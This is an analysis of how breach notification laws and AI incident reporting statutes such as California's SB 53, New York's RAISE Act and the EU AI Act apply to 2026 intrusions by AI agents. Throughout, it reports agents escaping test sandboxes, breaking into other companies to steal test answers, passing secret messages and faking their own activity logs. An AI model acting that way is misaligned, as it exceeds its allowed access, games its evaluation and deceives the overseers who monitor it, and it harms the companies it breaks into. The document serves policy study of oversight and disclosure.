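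The EU may soon relax these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports to the regulator only when the risk to individuals is high. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states agreed their own position on 21 October 2026. DiarioSabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) reports that this position would also lengthen deadlines and change which breaches companies must report. The Council must now negotiate with the European Parliament, so the 72-hour rule still applies. A higher threshold would remove many reports of break-ins in which an intruder looked at data but did little with it, as happened in several of the AI intrusions of 2026.

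The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) disclosure rule exists for investors. Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident* explains that a company must describe the nature, scope and timing of a material incident and its likely impact on the business. The four-day deadline starts when the company decides that the incident is material, which it must do without unreasonable delay.

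Banks want the SEC to repeal its cyberattack disclosure rule. ICBA (2026), a trade group for community banks, joined a letter arguing that published details can guide attackers. The banks would still report confidentially to their own regulators, but American Banker's *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule* points out that investors would be left uninformed. Independent researchers, who have traced several of OpenAI's incidents from public evidence, would be left uninformed too.

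Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, but the rule that will put it into effect is not yet final. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA. The proposed rule would cover an estimated 316,244 organisations in 16 sectors, according to PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure*.

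### Why the victim has to report and the developer does not

Suppose an agent escapes from a developer's test, breaks into a Californian online shop and copies the names and driving licence numbers of 2,000 customers in the state. The shop must write to those customers within 30 days of discovering the theft and send a copy to the state attorney general. If the GDPR also covers some of its customers, the shop has 72 hours to tell a European regulator. If the shop's shares are listed and the theft is material, it must also tell investors.

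The developer has none of these duties because it didn't own or license the customers' data or decide how the shop would use them. The securities rule doesn't cover the developer either, even if its shares are listed. The SEC defines a cybersecurity incident as an unauthorised occurrence on or through a company's information systems that endangers those systems or the information in them. The agent may have launched its attack through the developer's systems, but the systems it endangered belonged to the shop.

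This allocation makes sense for ordinary hacking, because the intruder is a criminal who will not send a report and the victim knows whose data it held. In the shop's case, the intruder is a model owned by an identifiable company that can read a transcript of the whole attack. If the shop doesn't notice the theft, the only party that knows about it has no duty under these laws to report it, and the 2,000 customers are not told. KQED noted the same gap in July. California law required hacked companies to reveal a breach, but nobody had to disclose publicly that their model had caused one.

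The laws still affect the developer's calculation, because a victim that has to tell its customers can't easily keep the intrusion quiet. In the earlier example, the victim had a 60% chance of noticing the intrusion and investigators had a 25% chance of tracing it, so the probability of discovery was 15%, below the 20% at which reporting became cheaper. Suppose the victim's notice brings in regulators, journalists and security researchers, and raises the chance of tracing the intruder to 40%. The probability of discovery is then 24%, and a developer that cares only about money should report.

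The extra pressure that notification laws put on developers to self-report depends on the victim noticing the breach. If the victim has only a 10% chance of noticing, the probability of discovery cannot exceed 10%, however good the investigators are. These laws therefore encourage reporting most when the agent was clumsy or the victim had good security. They would have done little in Anthropic's case, where the first two victims the company contacted had not noticed the breach.

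A developer that privately tells a victim about a breach can also start a notification deadline that the developer cannot stop. California gives the victim 30 days from "discovery or notification" to write to the people affected. Anthropic began contacting victims on 27 July 2026, so a victim that heard that day and had lost Californians' personal information would have had to send letters by 26 August. The letters need not name the intruder, but they must describe the breach in general terms where possible, and customers who receive one will ask who did it. A developer that hopes to settle things quietly with a victim may therefore have about a month.

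The victim company also pays for the notices. If it was the source of the breach and offers identity theft protection, California requires it to provide that protection free for at least 12 months to customers whose Social Security or driver's licence numbers were exposed. These costs give the company a reason to find the developer and seek compensation, which may make the developer hesitate to alert the company early.

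In many agent intrusions, even the victim would have no legal duty to disclose what happened. California's law does not cover access tokens like those that OpenAI's agents used on Hugging Face unless they come with information the law lists as personal. It also does not cover an agent that deletes a user's account without copying anything, because it applies only when data is acquired. The GDPR could cover the deletion. When Hugging Face published its notice, it was still unclear whether the intruder had taken customers' data, so the company may have disclosed the breach before any law required it to.

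### When an agent enters its developer's own systems

A developer is itself the victim if its agent breaks into the developer's own network, as OpenAI's agents did on 19 July 2026. Most large developers hold personal information about millions of users. The wording of California's law leaves room to dispute whether a developer would have to notify users if its agent reached their records.

The duty to notify arises when an "unauthorized person" has acquired the information. In law a person can be a human being or an organisation such as a company, and an AI model is neither. A developer could argue that no unauthorised person acquired the records if they never left its servers.

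The statute also excuses "good faith acquisition" of personal information by an employee or agent of the business, if it was for the purposes of the business and nobody misused the data or disclosed it further. In law, an agent is someone with authority to act for another, such as a contractor. The exception fits a runaway AI agent poorly, despite the shared word. Nobody authorised the AI agent to open the records, and cheating on a test is not one of the company's purposes. It is also strange to speak of a model's good faith when Anthropic's own researchers could not determine what Claude believed.

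The first argument is better than the second, but both fail if the agent sends the records somewhere outsiders can read them. OpenAI's agents left files on other companies' platforms, and the Mythos model posted its exploit on public websites. If such a file contained customers' passwords, the developer would have to assume that a stranger had found it.

Under European law, unauthorised access to personal data counts as a breach whether a burglar, an employee or a program was responsible. The developer must notify the regulator unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk, and it must record the breach either way. If the data stayed inside the company and nobody else saw it, the developer can reasonably argue that the risk was low.

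The SEC's definition of a cybersecurity incident is also broad. When the commission adopted its rule in 2023, it explained that an accidental occurrence counts as unauthorised. A listed developer that lost control of an agent in the company's own network would therefore have had a cybersecurity incident, and would have to file a report if investors would consider it important. The proposed CIRCIA rule covers most larger companies in critical sectors, including information technology, so a big developer may one day have to report such an event to CISA.

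The results below assume that the European law applies to the data. They follow from the wording of the laws, and courts do not appear to have applied these laws to an AI agent.

| What the agent does | Notice under California's law | Notice under the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Copies licence numbers from an outside company | The outside company | The outside company |
| Deletes a user's account at an outside company | None | The outside company, unless risk is unlikely |
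| Reads the developer's own user records, which stay inside | Probably none | The developer, unless risk is unlikely |
| Posts the developer's users' passwords in public | The developer | The developer |
| Leaks personal data that a business customer gave the developer to handle | The developer tells the customer, which tells the people affected | The developer tells the customer, which tells the regulator |
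| Takes test answers or model designs from the developer | None | None, if they contain no personal data |

A break-in by a human hacker can fall into the last row even when the hacker takes details of a developer's technology. Metz (2024) reported one such case in the New York Times article *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets, Raising Fears That China Could, Too*. Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told the board, and told employees at a meeting in April 2023. They did not tell the public or the FBI, because the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners and they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

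On those facts, California's law would not have required a notice, because design discussions are not personal information. OpenAI had no listed shares, so it did not have to file a Form 8-K to inform investors. The names on the messages would be personal data under the GDPR, but revealing who said what about model design probably puts the speakers at little risk. Yet the theft of such secrets could matter far more to the world than the theft of 501 email passwords, which would require a California business to notify 501 people and the attorney general.

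The public learned of the breach from a newspaper more than a year later. Long-term secrecy was unlikely because the employees who attended the meeting already knew. OpenAI's executives may have been right that the law didn't require disclosure, but they had applied a test that Congress and California designed for other purposes.

### What concealment cost Uber's security chief

In November 2016 two hackers told Uber that they had taken data from its systems. The data covered about 57 million users and drivers and included some 600,000 driving licence numbers, so notification laws clearly applied. Ten days before the hackers made contact, Joe Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, had testified to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) about a previous breach, which the FTC was still investigating.

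Uber paid the hackers $100,000 in bitcoin through its bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting security flaws. In return, the hackers signed agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. Sullivan told neither the FTC nor the people whose data had been taken. A new chief executive disclosed the breach in November 2017 and dismissed Sullivan. Uber paid $148 million in 2018 to settle with all 50 states and the District of Columbia.

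In October 2022 a federal jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of concealing a felony. In May 2023 a judge sentenced him to three years' probation, 200 hours of community service and a $50,000 fine, and warned that the next executive in his position should expect prison. An appeals court upheld the conviction in 2025.

The earlier formula treats the company as a single decision-maker, but individuals have to approve the concealment and sign the documents. A security chief who conceals a breach saves money mainly for the shareholders, while personally risking criminal punishment that the company cannot take on for him. The more clearly executives understand this, the harder it is for a company to find one who will agree to conceal a breach. Sullivan's case also shows that concealment can create evidence, because the false agreements helped to prove what Uber had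 known.

The threat would be weaker for a security chief at an AI developer. Sullivan's first crime depended on an investigation that was already under way, and his second on a felony committed by the hackers. Neither was a failure to send breach notices. US law against hacking generally requires an intentional act, so a developer whose agent escaped by accident can argue that nobody committed a felony. An AI policy specialist quoted by KQED thought a foreign state would probably have broken that law if it had done what OpenAI's models did to Hugging Face, but he was imagining a state that acted on purpose.

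Obstruction law is easier to apply to AI incidents. Once an agency is investigating a developer's security, an executive who hides a related incident from it takes much the same risk as Sullivan did. A government can therefore make it riskier to stay silent by opening an inquiry, even before any legislature has passed a reporting law for AI.

Uber's silence also harmed outsiders. The Justice Department noted that the hackers broke into other technology companies after Uber failed to report them. A developer that conceals an intrusion and fixes only its own sandbox similarly leaves other users of the same test environment exposed.

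### Whether the laws change what companies do

States adopted their laws at different times, which allowed Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti to estimate the laws' effect in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011). Using identity theft complaints to the FTC from 2002 to 2009, they compared the change in states that had just passed a law with the change in states that had not. This design removes fixed differences between states and nationwide trends. They found that the laws cut identity theft caused by data breaches by an average of 6.1%.

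Breaches caused at most about 35% of known identity thefts, so the laws reduced identity theft as a whole by around 2%. This estimate is uncertain because the data consist of complaints, and a letter about a breach may prompt people to notice and report thefts they would otherwise have missed, which would hide some of the benefit. The result suggests that breach laws modestly help people who can act on a warning. A company that learns an AI agent has its passwords can act at least as effectively by changing them.

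*Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) compared cyber-attacks that listed companies had disclosed with attacks that companies had withheld and outsiders later discovered. Share values fell by about 0.7% in the month of a disclosed attack, and by about 3.6% in the month that outsiders discovered a withheld one.

With these figures, the earlier formula would make reporting worthwhile above a discovery probability of about 19%, almost the same as in the invented example. Some of the gap probably reflects the severity of the attacks rather than a penalty investors impose for concealment. The researchers concluded that managers tended to withhold the more severe attacks, which would have hurt share prices even if the company had announced them at once. The true threshold for a severe attack is therefore likely to be higher than 19%.

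They also estimated that managers disclosed an attack when investors already thought there was about a 40% chance that one had happened. That probability differs from the chance of being caught, but OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack and Meta's confirmation of its own incident followed a similar pattern, with Anthropic the clearest exception.

More recent studies suggest that breach notification laws improve security but also encourage secrecy. In *Can Shareholders Benefit from Consumer Protection Disclosure Mandates?*, Ashraf and Sunder (2023) found that the laws reduced shareholders' risk and that companies took more steps to protect themselves. In *The Unintended Cost of Data Breach Notification Laws*, Obaydin, Xu and Zurbruegg (2024) found that share prices became more prone to sudden crashes after states passed such laws, which they interpret as a sign that managers were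 withholding bad news. Both effects could occur together, because a company that expects a breach to become public will try harder to prevent one, and its managers will have more to lose from admitting that prevention is failing.

There is less direct evidence about deadlines. California added its 30-day limit because the old standard, "without unreasonable delay", had not worked well. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 446 (Hurtado)* (2025) counted more than 240 large breaches reported to the attorney general in the first half of 2025. Companies had reported many of them more than a year after an intruder first accessed the data. But the new deadline runs from discovery, not first access. A company that took eleven months to notice the intruder and 30 days to send its letters would still meet it.

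Companies can also choose when to announce a breach within the deadline. *Data Breach Announcements and Stock Market Reactions* (Foerderer and Schuetz, 2022) found signs that companies announced breaches on days when other events were likely to dominate the news, and that their share prices fell less as a result. A 72-hour limit leaves far fewer such days to choose from than a 30-day limit.

The SEC's four-day rule led some companies to file under Item 1.05 before they had decided whether an incident was material. In May 2024, Erik Gerding, then a senior SEC official, encouraged companies to file such cases under Item 8.01, a voluntary heading, a response analysed in Jenner & Block's *The SEC’s Approach to Cybersecurity Disclosure Decisions*. The rental company Upbound Group used Item 8.01 in 2026 for incidents it considered immaterial, according to *Cybersecurity Incidents*, a guide to these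 filings. So a short deadline can produce early reports, at least where a company fears being late more than the publicity. An AI developer under the same rule might also report quickly, but it would first have to decide that its model's intrusion into somebody else's systems mattered to its own investors.

### What could carry over to AI incidents

The most useful model in these laws is a rarely discussed duty to tell another company that its data has been breached. Under the GDPR, a company that handles data on another's behalf must tell that other company about a breach without undue delay. California requires a business that maintains data it does not own to notify the owner immediately. A legislature could similarly require a developer that learns its model has entered someone else's systems to tell the victim. The victim could then change its passwords and decide which of its own customers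 to notify, and the developer would not have to judge whether the data was personal.

Such a duty would most affect a developer's incentive to report hidden incidents, where a victim's own duty has no effect. But at the 3% discovery probability estimated earlier for Anthropic's victims, a $100 million penalty for violating the duty would add only $3 million to the expected cost of not reporting.

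European guidance also partly addresses developers that avoid looking for incidents. Under *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023), issued by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the national regulators, the 72 hours begin when a company is reasonably certain that a breach has compromised personal data. On its own, that rule would reward a developer for leaving transcripts unread, and Anthropic's 72 hours for the January intrusion would not have started until August. But the guidelines also require a company to have measures to establish immediately whether a breach has happened. A developer that stored hundreds of millions of transcripts with no system for checking them would struggle to meet that standard.

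Reporting in stages suits AI incidents because a developer may know which systems its models entered long before it knows why, as Anthropic did in July. US securities filings work similarly. *Cybersecurity Incidents* records that River Financial, a bank holding company, filed a notice of a cyber incident on 25 June 2026 and amended it three times. If regulators expect amendments, a company has less reason to delay its first report until it is sure of everything.

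Under CIRCIA, nobody may sue a company merely for submitting a required report, and courts may not admit the report, or drafts written solely to prepare it, as evidence. Anyone who sues over the breach can still seek the underlying logs and emails. The same protection would reduce the legal risk to an AI developer of telling a regulator what its model had done, because victims could not use the report as evidence in court. The developer would still be liable for the intrusion.

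The conditions that trigger notification are the part of these laws that applies least well to AI incidents. California's law depends on whether someone took certain kinds of personal information, Europe's on the risk to individuals, and the SEC's rule on what investors would want to know. An AI agent that breaks out of its sandbox, explores a third party's network and leaves without taking anything might not meet any of these conditions.

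## Incident reporting laws for advanced AI in US states and the EU

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have laws that require AI developers to report certain incidents, even if nobody took any data. Only the Californian and European laws applied when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. California's emergency office concluded that its law did not require OpenAI to report the intrusion.

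### What California's SB 53 requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known by its bill number, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, sets out four kinds of critical safety incident that a developer must report:

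- Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without authority, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

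A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

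The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The report can be very short, but it must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description and whether the company was using the model internally. The developer may amend the report later.

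These reports are exempt from California's public records law. Cal OES may share them with the legislature, the governor or the federal government, and from January 2027 it must publish an anonymised summary every year. Members of the public can also file reports, so a victim could report an attack by a model, but Cal OES does not have to review reports from the public.

Every developer of a frontier model must report incidents, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million can be fined for not reporting. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can sue for it.

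An earlier version of California's SB 53 was stricter. Amendments made to answer opponents cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, limited some categories of incident to those that result in actual harm, and removed a requirement for independent audits, according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote shortly before the bill passed.

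In the earlier example, a $1 million fine barely lowers the 20% threshold at which reporting pays, and the original $10 million fine would have lowered it only to 18.2%. Few companies that cared only about money would decide differently under either fine, so the law depends mostly on developers' willingness to obey it.

### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois copied California's four categories almost word for word. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) differ mainly in their deadlines and penalties.

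| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Clock starts when the developer | Discovers the incident | Determines that it happened, or has facts supporting a reasonable belief | Has facts supporting a reasonable belief |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
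| Report goes to | Cal OES | Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| In effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 |

New York also weakened its law before it was final. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the state lowered the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

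When the reporting period starts could matter as much as how long it lasts. A company in California might argue that it has not "discovered" a critical safety incident until it has decided that the event meets the definition, which could take weeks of analysis. In New York and Illinois, the period can start before the company has reached that decision.

If the activity that OpenAI's on-call staff found on 27 June 2026 had been a critical safety incident, and they had recognised it as one the same day, a 72-hour rule would have required a report by 30 June. California's deadline would have been 12 July, the second day of the break-in at Hugging Face. Even an early report might not have prevented the attack, because none of the three laws' reporting provisions lets the agency that receives a report stop a test.

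Illinois also requires an independent third party to audit large developers each year for compliance with the law's transparency requirements. Neither California nor New York requires this (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Audits could make unreported incidents more likely to be discovered, because an auditor with access to internal records might find incidents that the company had missed or kept quiet. The developer may not make the auditor's payment depend on the result, but it still chooses the auditor.

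New York's Department of Financial Services can write detailed regulations, as the law firm Davis Polk points out, so it could clarify what counts as a deceptive technique without new legislation. California's Department of Technology reviews SB 53 each year and recommends changes to the definitions of frontier models and their developers, but the law does not require it to review the definition of an incident.

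### Testing the July intrusion against the definition

The incident must involve a frontier model, which is defined solely by the computing power used to train it. OpenAI has not published enough about the training of the models involved to show whether they qualify. The requirement could exclude many incidents at other companies. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had been trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. In August, an Anthropic witness had told Californian legislators that one of the models involved in the company's own incidents was not a frontier model, and had asked whether the threshold should be lower.

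Assuming that OpenAI's models were large enough for SB 53 to cover them, the incident still did not fit three of the law's four categories, which require harm. Nobody died or was hurt, and the damage was far below the $1 billion threshold. Even the $100 million in computing power that Hugging Face's chief executive requested was only a tenth of that. OpenAI had lost control of its models in any ordinary sense, but under SB 53 a loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or injury.

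Only the fourth category remains. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the intrusion might have met some of its requirements, but that it was far from clear that it met all of them.

**Deception of the developer.** This category in SB 53 applies only if the model used deception to get past the controls or monitoring. The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, which can be seen as deceiving the company, but they may simply have used every available means to finish the task. Breaking out of a sandbox through a software flaw is also closer to force than to deception. Arnold and Llerena observed that nothing public by then showed whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

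The evidence became stronger in August. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, summarised an investigation by METR and reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log is a deceptive technique that obviously subverts monitoring. A developer with this evidence would find it hard to deny that the model had deceived it.

The exclusion for evaluations covers only behaviour that the test was designed to bring out. OpenAI's test, ExploitGym, was designed to measure how well models could exploit software flaws inside a closed environment, not whether they would deceive OpenAI or attack a real company. Arnold and Llerena therefore thought the exclusion arguably did not apply. The earliest warning signs fall outside it even more clearly, because the agent that attacked the package server on 8 May was working on a spreadsheet.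 But the exclusion probably would apply to the Mythos escape in April, because a simulated user had told the model to try to get out.

Arnold and Llerena thought **materially increased catastrophic risk** was the hardest requirement to satisfy. Almost any improvement in a model's abilities increases the harm it could do, and a break-in with limited financial damage falls far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

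But the law's test is whether the event demonstrated an increased risk, and a near miss can do that. SB 53 lists a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control among the routes to catastrophe. The July incident involved both, with about 700 agents taking part. If they could get into a technology company's production systems to cheat on a test, a similar group might get into a hospital's or a power company's. However, the agents were after test answers, and there is no evidence that they could have caused damage on the scale the law requires.

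In July a developer could reasonably have concluded that it did not have to report. After the August findings this was much less clear, and the answer depended almost entirely on the meaning of "materially", which SB 53 does not define.

A company's lawyers would probably advise against filing a report unless they were sure that the law required it, even though the short, confidential form might encourage a cautious company to file when in doubt. The form requires the developer to explain why the incident qualifies. Under the fourth category, the developer has to state in writing that its own model deceived it and demonstrated an increased risk of catastrophe. The attorney general, who can sue the company, may see the report, and SB 53 has no equivalent of the federal CIRCIA provision that keeps incident reports out of evidence.

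### What California decided

On 10 August 2026, two committees of the California Assembly held a hearing on AI and cybersecurity. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, testified that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). He acknowledged that the public had learned of the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta through voluntary disclosure. A Cal OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

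Snow did not explain which requirement OpenAI's incident had failed to meet. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, went through several thresholds with him, including deaths, injuries and financial damage, but neither of them mentioned deception. *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), the committee's briefing paper for the hearing, also left out deception and described the law as covering incidents that cause death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage.

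Cal OES may have considered deception privately and rejected it. But Snow testified 16 days before OpenAI and METR published the strongest evidence of deception, and the office does not appear to have said whether it reconsidered. Other developers therefore know that a large intrusion is not always reportable, but they do not know why.

Bauer-Kahan also asked whether Cal OES had received any reports through its new online portal. Snow replied that the office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the incidents, but did not say whether any reports had come through the portal. The first annual summary, due by 1 January 2027, may show whether they had. The summary will be hard to keep anonymous because so few companies build frontier models that describing almost any serious incident would identify the developer.

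Other parts of SB 53 may have more effect on an incident like this one. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they manage the risk of a model getting around oversight during internal use. A developer that ignored its framework could be fined even if the resulting incident was not reportable. Large developers must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential, and SB 53 gives Cal OES express permission to forward incident reports but not the summaries. Arnold and Llerena criticise such limits because the federal government has more of the expertise needed to act on the information.

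The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This makes public accounts more reliable, but when an incident is not reportable, a developer risks a penalty for publishing a careless explanation and none for saying nothing. An exception for reasonable statements made in good faith reduces this problem, and should protect an honest early mistake like Anthropic's July claim about what its models had believed.

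### Protection for employees who speak up

If a company hides an incident, an employee who knows about it can still report it. SB 53 protects employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate.

If such an employee sues over retaliation, they have to show only that the disclosure probably contributed to the company's action. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. They must share the reports with directors and officers at least once a quarter, so a director who receives one can't easily claim later not to have known about the concern.

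These protections make discovery more likely. In the earlier example of ten employees, if legal protection raised each person's chance of telling an outsider from 3% to 5%, the chance that at least one would do so would rise from about 26% to about 40%. That increase would encourage reporting far more than a $1 million fine would.

However, the protection has the same gap as the reporting duty. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken SB 53 or that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to the public. If an intrusion is not reportable, keeping it secret does not break the reporting rule, so the employee would have to argue that the danger was catastrophic. A developer faces the same difficult judgement under the fourth category.

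An earlier draft of SB 53's whistleblower protections covered contractors, but legislators removed them. The law does not protect employees of outside evaluators such as Irregular if they report a client, even though these evaluators learned of several of the 2026 incidents before the developers did. It also does not protect anyone for going to the press. Illinois has similar protections, but New York's law has none, according to Davis Polk.

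### The European route

The EU's AI Act has the broadest reporting duty of these laws. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The EU act may therefore cover Claude models that fall outside SB 53.

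The act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to at least one death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. An intrusion that exposes personal data might also qualify, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, but no court appears to have ruled on such a case involving an AI agent.

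The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, interprets "without undue delay" as specific deadlines. The deadlines run from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved.

| Type of incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights and cyberattacks | 5 days |
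| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The developer must then send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. It must file the first report even if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model was the cause. This standard suits agent incidents much better than California's definition, because a developer can report without first deciding whether its model was being deceptive.

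If an agent's break-in at another company counts as a serious cybersecurity breach, OpenAI should have reported the Hugging Face intrusion by 25 July, five days after linking it to its own model. Anthropic, which identified its first three intrusions on 23 and 24 July, should also have reported them by 29 July, the day before it published. The Code is voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, but Meta refused, so Meta must comply with the act but isn't bound by the Code's deadlines.

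A developer could raise a stronger objection, because the AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. One of the two models that OpenAI first linked to the Hugging Face attack was an unreleased prototype, but the other, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already public. If only a prototype had been involved, OpenAI could have argued that it did not have to report the attack. The act does apply to testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase describes planned trials, and it is doubtful that it covers a model that escapes by accident. EU law may therefore not require developers to report incidents involving the unreleased models they test with the fewest restrictions.

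The reporting duty has applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum is $600 million. Adding a penalty of that size to the earlier example would make reporting worthwhile if the probability of discovery were above about 3%. Even with a much smaller fine, a European regulator could influence the decision to report far more than an American state could.

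No developer appears to have said publicly that it reported a 2026 incident to the AI Office, and the office does not appear to have announced any such report. Some companies may have reported privately, since the act protects confidential business information. Arnold and Llerena point out that the act also allows the EU to share such information with other countries under confidentiality agreements, so American officials might eventually learn from the EU about an incident at an American company.

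### Proposals since July

On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called for governments to force AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California for a stronger law, as described in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

OpenAI wants SB 53 to cover models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. The Next Web reports that OpenAI defines these incidents as behaviour that could get past an outside party's security and expose that party's confidential data. Reporting rules alone don't work if a company never reads its transcripts, because it won't discover anything to report. A monitoring duty would fix this weakness.

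The definition is also much easier to apply than the current one, because nobody has to work out what the model intended or whether a catastrophe has become more likely, but it covers only harm to outsiders. The results below follow from the wording of SB 53 and of OpenAI's request.

| Incident | Reportable under SB 53 now? | Covered by OpenAI's definition? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break in to Hugging Face | Disputed | Yes |
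| OpenAI's agents use a package server as a secret message board | Disputed | No, because no third party was affected |
| OpenAI's agents attack its own research network | Disputed | No, because the network belonged to OpenAI |
| Claude models enter companies during Irregular's tests | Probably not, because they did not deceive Anthropic to get online | Yes |
| Mythos Preview escapes its sandbox and posts the exploit | Probably not, because the test asked it to escape | Probably not |

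OpenAI's definition would therefore have covered the July incidents that embarrassed the industry, but not the message board from which people could have learned of the danger in May.

Critics suspected OpenAI's motives. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, said the extra costs would fall hardest on smaller developers and help protect OpenAI from competition, though he also thought the safeguards might be necessary. His concern applies more to monitoring, which OpenAI says uses a meaningful amount of computing power, than to reporting, which takes little work if the form is short. California could limit the monitoring duty to developers with revenue above $500 million, as it already does with safety frameworks.

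Lehane (2025), *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, an August 2025 letter from OpenAI's chief global affairs officer to California's governor, requested less state regulation. California then adopted a limited version of the proposal in SB 53, which lets Cal OES accept compliance with a federal incident reporting standard in place of its own if the federal standard is at least as strict. New York's law is similar but requires developers to send the state copies of their federal reports.

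No such federal standard existed when New York finished its law in March 2026. The process that the White House assigned to Emil Michael in October could produce one, but does not appear to have done so yet. Congress does not appear to have passed a reporting law for AI developers either. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would make developers submit advanced systems to a federal testing programme, but it has not become law. Lehane said in August that he wanted national safety standards and expected them in early 2027 at the earliest.

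In early September the legislators behind the three state laws, Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, proposed a voluntary pact. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that developers would negotiate limits on the pace of development with each other and third parties would verify compliance. The pact is mainly about slowing development, but verification could also expose hidden incidents. Verification would also help with the competitive problem, because rivals would have to open their records too.

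Wiener believes that SB 1047, the stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the Hugging Face attack. It would have given developers 72 hours to report events such as a model acting autonomously without a user's request, or a critical failure of technical controls. The attack fits both descriptions, but the bill would also have required that the event demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, so OpenAI could have raised much the same objection as it can under SB 53.

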